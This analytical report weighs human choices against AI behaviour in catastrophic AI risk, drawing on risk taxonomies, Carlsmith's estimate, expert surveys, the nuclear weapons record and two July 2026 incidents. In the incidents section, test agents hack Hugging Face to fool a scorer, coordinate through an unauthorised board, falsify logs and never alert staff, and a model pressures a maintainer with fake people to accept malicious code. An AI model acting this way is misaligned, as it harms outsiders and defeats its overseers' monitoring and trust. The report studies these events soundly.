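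They also count an event as intentional if the killers meant to kill only some of the victims. In one of their stories, governments program fleets of drones to attack automatically when an enemy crosses certain lines. One violation triggers another, and leaders who want to stop the escalation look weak to their own citizens. Almost everyone dies. No government wanted that, but the deaths count as intentional killing by states. Rules like these put every scenario in exactly one category, but they also determine in advance whether a mixed case counts as a risk from people or from machines. Neither taxonomy includes probabilities.

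### Counting the causes in published lists

*The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024), a database at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), collects AI risks from published lists, codes them by cause where possible, and provides the percentage for each cause. The March 2026 version contains 1,725 risks from 74 documents, and 1,480 of the risks had enough information to code.

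| Question | Shares of the risks |
|---|---|
| Whose decision or action causes it? | AI system 42%, humans 38%, both together or unclear 21% |
| Is the outcome intended? | Yes 35%, no 35%, the rest unclear |
| When does it happen? | After deployment 62%, before deployment 13%, both or unclear 25% |

These figures describe which risks were chosen for the lists, so they do not show that people and AI systems are about equally to blame. The entries range from plagiarism to pandemics, and each counts once. Suppose a list has nine risks from human action, each with a 0.1% chance of happening, and one from an AI system with a 5% chance. Humans would account for 90% of the entries, but the AI system would account for about 85% of the total probability.

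The count also rises when a writer splits one risk into five, or when several writers repeat the same risk. The MIT AI Risk Repository's *Repository Update* (2025) announced nine new documents and about 200 new categories of risk, which could shift the percentages without any change in the actual danger. Slattery and colleagues acknowledge that the database does not capture how likely or severe the risks are, or how they interact.

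Even for a single entry, the coder will blame the AI or its makers depending on whether they look at the harmful act or the system's design. For example, the database describes misaligned behaviour as something people may introduce while designing a system. Slattery and colleagues say that many risks come from people and AI systems together, but that the lists they collected seldom explained how.

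### Multiplying the steps to disaster

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), Joseph Carlsmith, then a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, estimated the probability of one route to catastrophe by breaking it into six steps. He considered AI systems that make and carry out plans, understand what they could gain by having power over people, and outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as scientific research or military strategy. Such a system might seek power that nobody meant it to have, because power is useful for almost any aim.

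Carlsmith estimated the probability of each step by 2070, assuming that all the earlier steps had come true.

| Step | Mainly concerns | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Building such systems becomes possible and affordable | Technical progress | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | Incentives | 80% | 52% |
| Safe ones are much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look attractive to deploy | Technical difficulty | 40% | 20.8% |
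| Some deployed systems seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | Deployment | 65% | 13.5% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | Society's response | 40% | 5.4% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | Value of the outcome | 95% | 5.1% |

An existential catastrophe, in Carlsmith's sense, destroys humanity's long-term potential. He rounded the result to 5%.

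If governments halved the probability of strong incentives, from 80% to 40%, the total would be 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95, or 2.6%. If researchers halved the probability that safe systems are much harder to build, from 40% to 20%, the total would be 0.65 × 0.80 × 0.20 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95, which is also 2.6%. Halving any other step has the same effect, so a product can't show that either incentives or technical difficulty is the main factor. The shares in the earlier example of joint causes added up to more than 100% for the same reason.

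Carlsmith was, however, more uncertain about some steps than others. If he had become certain that safe systems are much harder to build, his total would have risen from 5.1% to 12.8%. Certainty about the incentives would have raised it only to 6.4%. Evidence about technical difficulty could therefore have raised his estimate more, but this difference reflects how uncertain he was about each step and doesn't measure how much of the danger technical difficulty causes.

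The labels in the table also separate human and technical causes more neatly than Carlsmith's reasoning does. His doubts about incentives were mostly technical and had little to do with human restraint. He thought many useful tasks might not require planning and strategic understanding. His reasons for the third step, by contrast, include competition, since some developers might knowingly deploy a system that could be unsafe. They also include opacity, since developers select systems for good performance without directly controlling or understanding the systems' aims. At the deployment step, he expected less responsible developers to go first and put pressure on the rest.

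Because of this overlap, a real policy would probably change several steps at once. For example, if a treaty halved the probability of strong incentives and also reduced the deployment step from 65% to 50% because fewer companies were racing, the total would fall to 2.0%.

Carlsmith warned readers to hold the numbers "very lightly". People hesitate to give any single step a very high probability, so an argument with more steps tends to produce a lower overall probability. A catastrophe could also happen without all six steps, for example if someone built such a system out of curiosity, and he would have added a percentage point or two for cases like this. But most of the people he discussed the subject with were already worried about it, which may have raised his estimate.

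*Eli's review of Is power-seeking AI an existential risk* objects that Carlsmith's framing may bias estimates downwards. Carlsmith asks what must go wrong for a catastrophe to happen, but one could also ask what must go right for the world to become safe and stay that way. In an invented example, if safety needed four things, each with an 80% chance of success given the others, the chance of failure would be 59%. The choice of steps can therefore matter as much as the evidence about each one.

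By May 2022 Carlsmith had raised his overall estimate to more than 10%, without publishing new figures for each step in the report. His original numbers are now mainly of historical interest. His 65% estimate for building such systems by 2070 looks low now that AI does a growing share of the work of building its successors. Raising only that figure to 100% would bring his original total to 7.9%.

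### Sudden and gradual catastrophe

The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh thinks most writing about existential risk from AI assumes a sudden catastrophe. Kasirzadeh's *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) calls this the "decisive" hypothesis, in which an extremely powerful system abruptly kills everyone or permanently ruins humanity's future. Under the alternative "accumulative" hypothesis, smaller disruptions build up and weaken institutions, markets and trust until a modest shock causes a collapse from which people cannot recover. Climate change is similar, since each emission seems minor but together they can change the climate irreversibly.

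Kasirzadeh illustrates this with a story set in 2040, in which each problem makes the others harder to deal with. Hackers have turned household devices into networks that attack power grids. Small laboratories use AI to design deadlier pathogens, and fake videos have made it hard to agree on basic facts. Citizens resist close government surveillance, and governments respond with more of it. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025.

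This complicates any division of the danger between people and systems. After a sudden catastrophe, investigators could look for one AI system and the people who built it. In the world of 2040, a government chose surveillance, a criminal chose to attack a grid and employers chose to automate, but nobody chose the collapse. A coder would record many intended human actions if they classified each part separately, but an unintended outcome if they classified the whole. Dividing the blame by the size of each disruption wouldn't work either, because Kasirzadeh's disruptions amplify each other.

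Ignorance also matters in a gradual catastrophe, but here it is ignorance of how thousands of models, companies and governments will affect one another. Interpretability research might reveal exactly how each model works without revealing this. Better understanding of individual models would therefore help less in a gradual catastrophe than in one caused by a single misaligned system.

The two hypotheses can also overlap. Kasirzadeh cites Carlsmith as an example of the decisive view, but Carlsmith counted the combined damage from many systems and did not assume that any single system would take over. His argument still requires AI systems that seek power, whereas the collapse in Kasirzadeh's story could happen without such systems.

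### What experts expected in 2025

In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) report the largest recent expert survey to compare these dangers. They recruited 272 specialists in AI risk from 37 countries and questioned them in three rounds between September and November 2025; 214 completed all three. The survey used the Delphi method, in which participants see the group's anonymous answers and reasons after each round and can revise their own.

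For each risk in their own field, participants divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, to show how likely each level was over the next five years. They did this once on the assumption that governments and companies would add no new safeguards, and once assuming "pragmatic", cost-effective ones. The average chances of catastrophic harm included these:

| Risk | No new safeguards | Pragmatic safeguards |
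|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
| Concentration of power | 18.0% | 11% |
| Misalignment | about 17% | 9% |
| Competition between developers or states | 16.6% | 7% |

On these figures, misuse is slightly more likely than misalignment to cause a catastrophe, but the difference is too small to show which is the greater risk. The 95% confidence interval for weapons and cyberattacks alone runs from 15.1% to 27.5%. The highest-rated risk, dangerous capabilities, covers harm from malicious people, misaligned systems and accidents, so it can't be attributed to people or systems alone. One participant said that such capabilities emerge as developers make systems larger, and are therefore hard to predict and control. On that explanation, the risk comes from both the systems' opacity and the decision to build them.

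Competition also differs in kind from a cyberattack, because it makes other disasters more likely but doesn't kill anyone by itself. Saeri and colleagues found that 18 of the 24 risks had at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, and the other six had more than a 5% chance. Those minimums add up to 210%, so the estimates must overlap heavily and cannot be shares of one total.

Their definition of catastrophe was also much broader than mass death or a lasting loss of control. It included any event that caused more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in financial losses. By Carlsmith's figure, Hurricane Katrina cost about $160 billion. Forecasters in earlier tournaments put the chance of catastrophe by 2030 at only 0.01% to 0.35%, but they used much stricter definitions, such as 800 million deaths. Saeri and colleagues add that their participants were specialists in AI risk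 with no proven record as forecasters, and that people who volunteer for such surveys may be unusually worried.

Saeri and colleagues asked participants to name the three risks that most concerned them, whatever their own specialism, but did not ask which route to catastrophe was likeliest. Participants most often chose weapons and cyberattacks (26.8%), followed by concentration of power (23.5%) and disinformation and influence (22.1%). All three depend heavily on what people do with AI, but dangerous capabilities came close behind at 21.6%. No risk attracted a majority, and the question covered any harm by 2030, so the ranking only weakly supports blaming human decisions for catastrophe.

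The effect of safeguards may be more informative. Pragmatic measures cut the estimated risk from competition by more than half, compared with a little under half for dangerous capabilities and for weapons and cyberattacks. Participants may have thought the risk from competition was easier to reduce. But Saeri and colleagues deliberately left the safeguards vague, and different people rated different risks, so some of the gap could come from each group imagining different safeguards.

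Participants also rated how responsible different groups were for dealing with each risk. Developers of general-purpose AI, and the governments, regulators and standards bodies that oversee them, typically scored 4 or 5 out of 5, while members of the public scored 2 or 3. Saeri and colleagues' score combined who ought to act, who is able to, and whose actions contribute to the harm, so participants gave different kinds of reasons. One held developers responsible because they decide how a model is designed, while another thought governments even more responsible because protecting the public "ultimately falls on them".

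## Two AI incidents of July 2026: what was chosen and what was not understood

In July 2026, AI models taking cybersecurity tests attacked people and companies that had nothing to do with the tests. One test took place at OpenAI and the other at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced AI. In both, the models worked as agents, taking many steps on their own with software tools to reach a goal. Investigators have since published detailed accounts of what people had decided beforehand and what surprised them. The rival explanations of AI danger can therefore be compared with real events as well as forecasts.

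### The attack on Hugging Face

Between 11 and 13 July, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which runs an online library of AI models and datasets. The agents were attempting ExploitGym, a test with 898 tasks. Each task involves a specified software flaw, which the agent must use to retrieve a hidden code, called a flag. OpenAI runs such tests to learn how well a model can hack and what safeguards it will need.

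OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents and intended each to work alone. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 of them used an unauthorised message board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week. About 700 took part in the attack. Around 95% of the agents involved ran on a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which is public. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research. OpenAI gave them access but did not pay them.

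OpenAI later reported that the agents had run code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, obtained credentials and some internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. By 19 July they had also gained full control of one of OpenAI's research clusters. OpenAI found no effect on its customers' data. Hugging Face announced the breach on 16 July. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) reports that on 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether OpenAI's data was affected. Three days later, OpenAI worked out that its agents were responsible.

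### What OpenAI had decided

OpenAI chose to train the research model, to teach some agents to share work with each other, and to let some agents in the test reason for far longer than its products allow. It also removed the safeguards used in those products, since a filter that blocks hacking would hide how well a model can hack. This decision exposed Hugging Face, but it is easier to defend than it sounds, because OpenAI was trying to learn what the model could do, and testing without safeguards is one of the few ways to find out.

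The gap in monitoring is harder to excuse. As a model works, it writes out its reasoning in a text called a chain of thought. OpenAI had software that reads these texts and flags signs of trouble. The company used it on many training runs and most of its internal coding agents, but not on the ExploitGym tests.

Staff had also received warnings. In late May, one team noticed that an agent was using a message board and that agents had reached the internet without permission. On 27 June, a security tool raised an alarm about an earlier ExploitGym run, and the on-call staff advised that OpenAI did not need to stop it. On 4 July, the agents overloaded an internal service so badly that it failed. OpenAI repaired the service and closed the gaps it had found, but the leaders of the response did not realise what the agents' messages to each other meant. Testing resumed on 7 July, four days before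 the break-in. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) says OpenAI "missed and failed to act on several warning signs".

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) estimates that the company's current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. That estimate may be too favorable, because OpenAI improved its monitors with hindsight about this incident. An alert also helps only if somebody acts on it, and the run continued after the alarm of 27 June.

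OpenAI also built a new test to measure how readily a model attacks infrastructure during ExploitGym. With the surrounding software and standing instructions that ChatGPT uses, the rate could fall by a factor of more than 100. So developers can greatly reduce a behaviour without fully understanding it. But a company that runs many agents may still have a problem. If, hypothetically, 5% of 20,000 agents would attack, a hundredfold cut would reduce the attackers from 1,000 to 10. Even a few could matter, because in July a single agent found working Hugging Face credentials and shared them with all the others.

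### What took OpenAI by surprise

OpenAI had not expected isolated agents to organise themselves. Wijk and colleagues describe one agent that handed out hundreds of assignments, and others that risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the group. OpenAI believes this behaviour began when models generalised from their training in teamwork, but Wijk and colleagues did not investigate how it arose in training. If OpenAI is right, the behaviour resulted from a deliberate choice to train models in teamwork, though nobody chose the behaviour itself.

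The motive was unexpected too. The agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how to fool an automatic scorer. Their written reasoning shows that they expected it to reject a flag obtained in the wrong way. They did not need to steal the answers, because within hours of finding each other they had worked out how to produce the flag for any task. OpenAI's scorer did not check how an agent had found its flag, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

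Agents running on the same model did not all behave alike. At the height of the attack, over 90% of those active on the message board joined in, but some wrote that the hacking was unethical and refused. One hesitated until another agent told it to go ahead, then treated that message as authorisation. None of the 1,200 agents alerted OpenAI's staff, according to Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation*. Even someone with a good understanding of how the model behaves alone might not have predicted what its copies would do together.

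The agents wrote much of this down in plain English as it happened. They often noted that they were going beyond their task, then continued because the task was impossible and their peers were doing the same. OpenAI could not have read the model's weights in this way, but it could have read these notes, and for several days it did not know what was happening partly because it had not read them.

The investigation afterwards left some questions open. Wijk and colleagues had six days on OpenAI's premises, concentrated on the events of 7 to 13 July, and could not question the main model. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, the word fragments that models process, so the investigators relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse them. It often made mistakes, and it was one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. Agents had also falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts.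 The cases the investigators found were obvious experiments, but they could not rule out subtler falsification. They also did not examine whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances.

### The UK test

AISI had given its agents internet access, so they did not have to break out to reach it. According to the *Incident Report*, AISI ran a hacking challenge 122 times across seven models. In 10 of those runs, between 25 and 28 July, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions aimed at real people and organisations. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 accounted for 17 of them and GPT-5.6 Sol for two.

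In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to press the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused. AISI stopped every run within an hour of its security team raising the alarm and found no evidence of real-world harm.

Like OpenAI, AISI had switched off the filters that block hacking to measure what the models could do. It had judged open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models and admits that it was too slow to revisit that judgement. It also had not told the agents to leave outsiders alone, because it was unclear whether models with alignment training needed that instruction. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions made the challenge look impossible within the rules. That mistake cannot fully explain the misbehaviour, since agents also misbehaved in runs where they had what they needed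 to solve the challenge properly.

During the attack, Mythos 5 referred to the people it was targeting as "personas", as if they were part of the exercise. If this was an honest mistake, evidence that they were real should have stopped the attack. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) replayed the incident in a simulation to test this. The researchers edited the summary that served as the model's memory of its earlier work, adding up to 16 pieces of evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test. The attack rate did not fall, and Mythos 5 attacked in every run even with all 16 pieces added. Yet when the researchers asked it directly, it usually answered that an attack would harm a real person.

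Järviniemi and colleagues call this "motivated reasoning", because the model's bad arguments always favoured carrying on. For example, it took a file meant for AI coding assistants as a sign that the maintainer was an AI, although human programmers use such assistants too. The researchers suspect that training which favours finishing tasks caused this behaviour, but they lacked the information about Anthropic's training needed to confirm it.

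An explicit order not to attack reduced attacks much more than evidence about the target did. With such an order, Mythos 5 attacked in 3 of 25 runs (12%), down from every run. The researchers find it worrying that the model still attacked at all. But the drop also suggests that a clear prohibition could have prevented many of these attacks, and AISI could have given one in a sentence or two.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) counts unauthorised actions in nine of Mythos 5's 43 runs. The company regarded the conduct as seriously dishonest. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic rated it about as serious as an earlier incident in which the same model uploaded a malicious package to a public software library. Anthropic thought the new case strayed slightly less from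 the task, because the model had tried permitted methods first.

Anthropic also suggests that better alignment training may partly explain why its newer models attack less. In 100 simulated scenarios, Järviniemi and colleagues found that Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs, Mythos 5.1 in 0.3% and Opus 5.5 in none. But the newer models were also much more likely to recognise alignment tests. AISI's researchers therefore cannot tell how much of the drop is due to the models being safer and how much is due to their being better at spotting tests.

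### Sorting the causes

| Factor | OpenAI's test | AISI's test | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Powerful model | OpenAI trained it for research | Anthropic trained it; AISI chose to test it | Choice |
| Safeguards off | To measure full ability | To measure full ability | Choice |
| Route to the internet | Agents exploited unknown software flaws | AISI left access open | Ignorance at OpenAI, choice at AISI |
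| Weak monitoring | Chain-of-thought monitors not running | No monitoring built for the test | Choice, perhaps by default |
| Impossible tasks | No model had ever solved 198 of the 898 | Faulty instructions in some runs | Ignorance about the test |
| The agents' conduct | Mass coordination to fool a scorer | Deception of a real person | Ignorance about the model |
| Competition | No direct evidence | AISI sells no models | Pressure, at most indirect |

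The factors worked together, so adding up the rows would repeat the mistake of counting entries in a list of risks. The impossible tasks, for instance, mattered because of how the agents responded to them. According to OpenAI, 93% of the tasks agents discussed on the message board during the attack were among the 198 that no model had solved.

The table also distinguishes not understanding a model from not knowing how its task or test was set up. Discovering that a task was impossible or an instruction was wrong did not require interpretability research. Similarly, people can understand a model perfectly without knowing that its test is connected to the internet. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three other incidents in which Claude models reached real computer systems because of a misconfigured test environment.

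There is little evidence that competitive pressure contributed to the incidents. None of the investigations shows that fear of rivals led OpenAI to leave its monitors off or resume testing, and AISI took similar risks although it had no product to launch. OpenAI does say that its precautions since the attack, including a pause in some training, have brought significant costs and delays, which a company in a race might well want to avoid. Competition may have mattered less directly, by making models improve faster than AISI reconsidered its precautions.

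If OpenAI had fully understood its model, it would have known that agents given impossible tasks might band together and attack outsiders. It would then have had strong reasons to isolate the test better or retrain the model, and the attack probably would not have happened in the same way. The same is true of AISI, which left the internet open because it did not anticipate what the agents would do with it. Poor understanding of the models was therefore an important cause of both incidents. But this conclusion assumes that people would have acted on what they knew, and OpenAI's staff let the June run continue after linking the suspicious activity to it.

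Full understanding would also not stop people who want such an attack. In *July's breakout at OpenAI was far more complex than initially realized* (Defense One), Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI predicts that equally capable models will soon be freely available without safeguards, and that criminals will use them to make money. Safeguards can also hinder defenders. When Hugging Face's engineers tried to analyse the break-in with OpenAI's tools, the protections against misuse blocked them, and they switched to a Chinese model that anyone can download.

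A much weaker model would have been just as opaque but could not have done this. OpenAI illustrates this, perhaps unintentionally, with a well-known boat-racing game from about a decade ago, in which an AI player kept circling to collect the same targets instead of finishing the race. Like the agents in July, it pursued a score in a way its makers had not intended, but it only lost the race as a result.

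The UK data partly support this. When Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 did not complete an attack in the simulations, they mostly cited practical obstacles in their reasoning, so they might attack more often if they were more capable. Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5 usually stopped because they judged the attack harmful or outside the task. Capability made the attacks possible, but it does not explain why one strong model attacked in 60% of runs and its successors almost never did. That difference must come largely from their training, their awareness of being tested, or both.

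### Safety lapses or warnings

The incidents can look like ordinary failures of safety management. OpenAI left monitors off, underestimated warnings and restarted a test before it understood what had gone wrong. AISI gave hacking agents open access to the internet. The remedies are familiar from other industries, and both organisations have begun to isolate tests, watch them in real time and clarify who can stop a run. The hundredfold drop under ChatGPT's normal setup fits this reading, as does the maintainer's refusal of the malicious code. Narayanan and Kapoor, who favour limited access and circuit breakers, could reasonably say that the incidents show what happens without them.

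OpenAI nevertheless calls the attack a "warning shot" and says that today's models make loss-of-control incidents possible. One reason is its finding that some agents, once they had the opportunity, stopped working on their own tasks to gather access and credentials that might be useful to the group. This is consistent with Carlsmith's argument that power is useful for almost any aim, although these agents were only trying to pass a test. Another reason is that agents tampered with the records that investigators would later need. Cotra warns in Defense One's report that another jump of this size "could put us in very dangerous territory".

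These readings are compatible, because one explains how the incidents happened and the other concerns what stronger agents might do. They lead to different policies only if people disagree about whether ordinary precautions can keep up with stronger agents. AISI's experience gives some reason to doubt that they can. It had good security staff and responded quickly, yet it concluded that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on alert people rather than on a technical barrier that would reliably stop a more capable agent. But neither organisation had its best precautions in place, so the incidents cannot show that those precautions would have failed.

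The absence of casualties is weak evidence either way. If half of all such incidents killed people, there would still be a one-in-four chance that two in a row caused no deaths. The incidents also differ from near misses in aviation. When two airliners pass within metres of each other, everyone knows that a small change would have killed the passengers. A break-in at Hugging Face would lead to mass death only after many further steps, and nobody knows how likely most of those steps are.

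The incidents show that agents can coordinate by the hundred without permission, and that a model can deceive a real person although nobody told it to. People had treated both as speculative. On Carlsmith's list of steps, the incidents raise the probability that safe systems are hard to build and that unsafe ones will seek power. They are much weaker evidence about whether the damage would grow until people could not recover. OpenAI's agents rebuilt their message board after a repair had wiped it, but nobody was trying to shut them down at the time. Staff at AISI stopped the runs within an hour of understanding what was happening.

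## Nuclear weapons: built knowingly, then kept to nine states

Nuclear weapons provide more than eighty years of evidence on whether people can hold back from a technology they know is dangerous, while the incidents of July 2026 are too recent to settle the question. The first builders knew that the bomb, if it worked, could destroy a city, and they built it anyway. Later, many governments that could have built nuclear weapons chose not to, and only nine countries have them today.

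### Why the United States built the bomb

In December 1938 scientists in Germany found the first sign of nuclear fission, in which a uranium nucleus splits and releases energy and neutrons. The neutrons can split more nuclei, so a chain reaction might produce an enormous explosion. Governments reacted within months. According to *Novel Technologies and the Choices We Make*, in Issues in Science and Technology, by April 1939 the German education ministry was banning uranium exports and holding a secret meeting on military uses. Japan began a study of fission weapons the same month. In August Albert Einstein signed a letter warning President Roosevelt that such a bomb was possible, and Roosevelt received it in October.

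The physicist Leo Szilard, who helped draft that letter, had also tried to slow things down by asking other physicists in spring 1939 to stop publishing their findings on fission. They refused because they wanted credit for their discoveries. Szilard then proposed that journals accept papers but hold back the sensitive ones until it was safe to print them, and some journals agreed. In Leningrad, the physicist Igor Kurchatov and his colleagues noticed that papers on fission had become scarce in the American journal *Physical Review*. They took this as confirmation that the weapon was a serious possibility and pressed Moscow harder to act.

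Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist, joined the British and American project because he had convinced himself that the Allies could stop Germany from using the bomb only by having one too and threatening to retaliate. He gave this explanation in a 1985 article, quoted in *Leaving the Manhatten Project* (Miller, 2005). He never expected the Allies to use the bomb. They did not know how far the Germans had got and feared the worst. In the race model of Armstrong and colleagues, ignorance about rivals often reduced the danger, but here it helped to start the race.

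In June 1942 the American government brought the scattered research groups together in the Manhattan Project. In *Rotblat Account*, Rotblat recalls a dinner in March 1944 at which General Leslie Groves, who commanded the project, said its real purpose was to subdue the Soviet Union, then an ally. By the end of that year it was clear that Germany had abandoned its own bomb. Rotblat asked to leave and sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve. In *Retrospective*, Holdren calls him the only scientist to leave the project on moral grounds.

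Rotblat wondered why the others had stayed, since many had also joined out of fear of Germany. The reason he heard most often was curiosity about whether their calculations were right. Some thought the bomb would save American lives by ending the war with Japan quickly. Others agreed the project should have stopped but feared for their careers. He believed most of his colleagues had no scruples about the work and were content to let someone else decide how to use it.

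These are one man's recollections after forty years, and security officers had forbidden him to discuss his reasons with colleagues before he left. But the dates support his account. Germany surrendered in May 1945, the first test took place in July, and the United States bombed Hiroshima and Nagasaki in August. Fear of Germany explains why the project began, but not why it continued after the surrender. Groves's remark suggests that, for some of those in charge, the Soviet Union had already replaced Germany as the reason to build the bomb.

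### Could a bomb set fire to the air?

During the war, some Manhattan Project physicists worried that a nuclear explosion might destroy the world. Air is mostly nitrogen, and at a high enough temperature nitrogen nuclei can fuse and release energy. If that energy heated the surrounding air until it fused too, the reaction might spread around the planet. Arthur Compton, one of the project's scientific leaders, later said it was "better to accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to run that risk.

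Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Edward Teller set out the calculation in a 1946 report. They compared the rate at which fusing nitrogen would add energy to very hot air with the rate at which the air would lose energy through the radiation electrons give off as they pass close to nuclei. Most of this radiation escapes because air is highly transparent to it. If the losses exceed the gains, the air cools and the reaction dies out.

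Nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei react with each other, so the three physicists deliberately exaggerated the danger, assuming, for example, that nearly every collision between two nuclei would cause a reaction. Even then, the losses "always overcompensate the gains", according to the abstract quoted in Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*. The margin narrowed as the temperature rose, and at the most extreme temperatures they considered, the losses were less than three times the gains. But no bomb then under consideration could heat enough air to such temperatures. Heating the necessary ball of air, about 57 metres in radius, would have taken the energy of more than a thousand tonnes of bomb fuel burning with perfect efficiency. By comparison, the Hiroshima bomb contained about 64 kilograms of uranium, of which roughly one kilogram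 split.

The physicists still wanted more work on the question, because the argument was complex and had little experimental support. Their report is also dated a year after the first test. Konopinski and Teller had apparently written an earlier one in 1943, and the wartime reasoning was probably similar but rested on less evidence. In October 1945, Teller wrote to the physicist Enrico Fermi that the risk had been greater at the first test because the conclusions then relied on longer extrapolations. Later work strengthened the conclusion. In 1979, two physicists at Livermore, an American weapons laboratory, found that a fusion reaction could spread through the oceans only if seawater contained twenty times as much deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen, as it does and someone set off a bomb of 20 million megatons.

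This check worked because the physicists had equations for each process. They could use pessimistic values for every uncertain number and still get a safe answer, which nobody can yet do for an opaque AI model. But the equations covered only what the air would do. Teller wrote in the same letter to Fermi that the danger of the hydrogen bomb "does not lie in physical nature but in human behavior".

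### The decision to build the hydrogen bomb

The hydrogen bomb, which its designers called the "Super", would use a fission bomb to ignite fusion in deuterium. The idea became urgent in 1949, when the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb. Carl Robichaud, who works on nuclear risk at the grant-maker Longview Philanthropy, writes in Asterisk that an American intelligence report that year had put the earliest possible date for such a test at 1950 and the most likely date at mid-1953.

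The Atomic Energy Commission, which ran the American weapons programme, asked its scientific advisers, the General Advisory Committee (1949), whether to begin an all-out effort. The committee met on 29 and 30 October under J. Robert Oppenheimer, the wartime director of the Los Alamos laboratory, and none of the eight members present endorsed the effort.

Their main objection was to the weapon's scale. Once designers had solved ignition, they could make the explosion as large as they wanted by adding more deuterium, which was cheap. The members expected the weapon to have hundreds of times the explosive effect of existing bombs and to be able to damage hundreds of square miles. Using it would kill vast numbers of civilians, and six of the eight warned that it might become "a weapon of genocide". They were also alarmed by the radioactivity that a few such bombs might spread around the world.

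They also considered the objection that the Soviet Union might build a hydrogen bomb anyway. They argued that an American hydrogen bomb would not deter the Soviets from building one, and that if the Soviets ever used theirs, the large American stock of atomic bombs would be just as effective in reprisal. On this view, the United States did not need to build one first. The committee did not oppose nuclear weapons in general. In the same report, it asked for studies of how to produce more bomb material and for more work on battlefield atomic weapons.

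The six thought the United States should renounce the hydrogen bomb unconditionally. The other two, Fermi and I. I. Rabi, called it "an evil thing considered in any light" but wanted to invite other nations to join in a pledge not to build it. They thought the pledge could work even without inspectors. The committee had concluded that only a real test could show whether a design worked, and Fermi and Rabi thought it highly probable that other countries could detect such a test. The scientists' uncertainty about the weapon therefore made restraint easier to check.

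President Truman decided otherwise. On 31 January 1950 he announced that he had told the commission to continue work on all atomic weapons, "including the so-called hydrogen or superbomb", until there was a satisfactory plan for international control (Truman Library, *Statement by the President on the Hydrogen Bomb*, 1950). His letter to the commission's chairman that day was narrower. It ordered the commission to find out whether the weapon was technically feasible, according to the summary in *Page 4 from Truman. Papers of Harry S Truman. President's Secretary's Files* (2023). The next day Senator Arthur Vandenberg suggested offering to suspend the project as soon as the Soviet Union allowed adequate international control. When a reporter raised the idea on 2 February, Truman declined to comment, according to a transcript from the Truman Library (1950).

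The United States exploded its first large fusion device in 1952, and the Soviet Union tested a comparable weapon in 1955. The committee had doubted that the Soviets would manage this within a decade, but its argument about reprisal did not depend on that. A bigger weakness was that nobody knew whether Stalin would have joined a pledge, because the United States never offered him one. Robichaud quotes the Soviet diplomat Andrei Gromyko, who wrote decades later that he was certain Stalin would not have given up the atomic bomb, because he knew Truman would not give up his. That makes a pledge look unlikely, although giving up an existing weapon is harder than agreeing not to build one that neither side has.

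### What ignorance added at Castle Bravo

On 1 March 1954 the United States tested a hydrogen bomb, code-named Castle Bravo, at Bikini Atoll in the Marshall Islands. Its designers expected a yield of about 6 megatons, equal to 6 million tons of TNT, but the actual yield was 15. Brookings' *Castle Bravo the largest U.S. nuclear explosion* attributes the difference to their underestimating the fuel, a compound of lithium and deuterium. They had counted on one form of lithium, which made up 40% of the lithium in the fuel, but the rest contributed far more than they expected. The full explanation is still secret, according to the National Security Archive's *60th Anniversary of Castle BRAVO Nuclear Test* (2014).

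Radioactive debris fell on Rongelap, an inhabited atoll 110 miles away, and on others beyond it. It also fell on 23 Japanese fishermen whose boat was 14 miles outside the area the US Navy had closed. American forces evacuated more than 230 people. Many islanders suffered lasting harm to their health, and one of the fishermen died that September of liver disease the radiation may have made worse. "We didn't know what the hell we were doing", one weapons designer says in the National Security Archive's *Castle BRAVO at 70* (2024).

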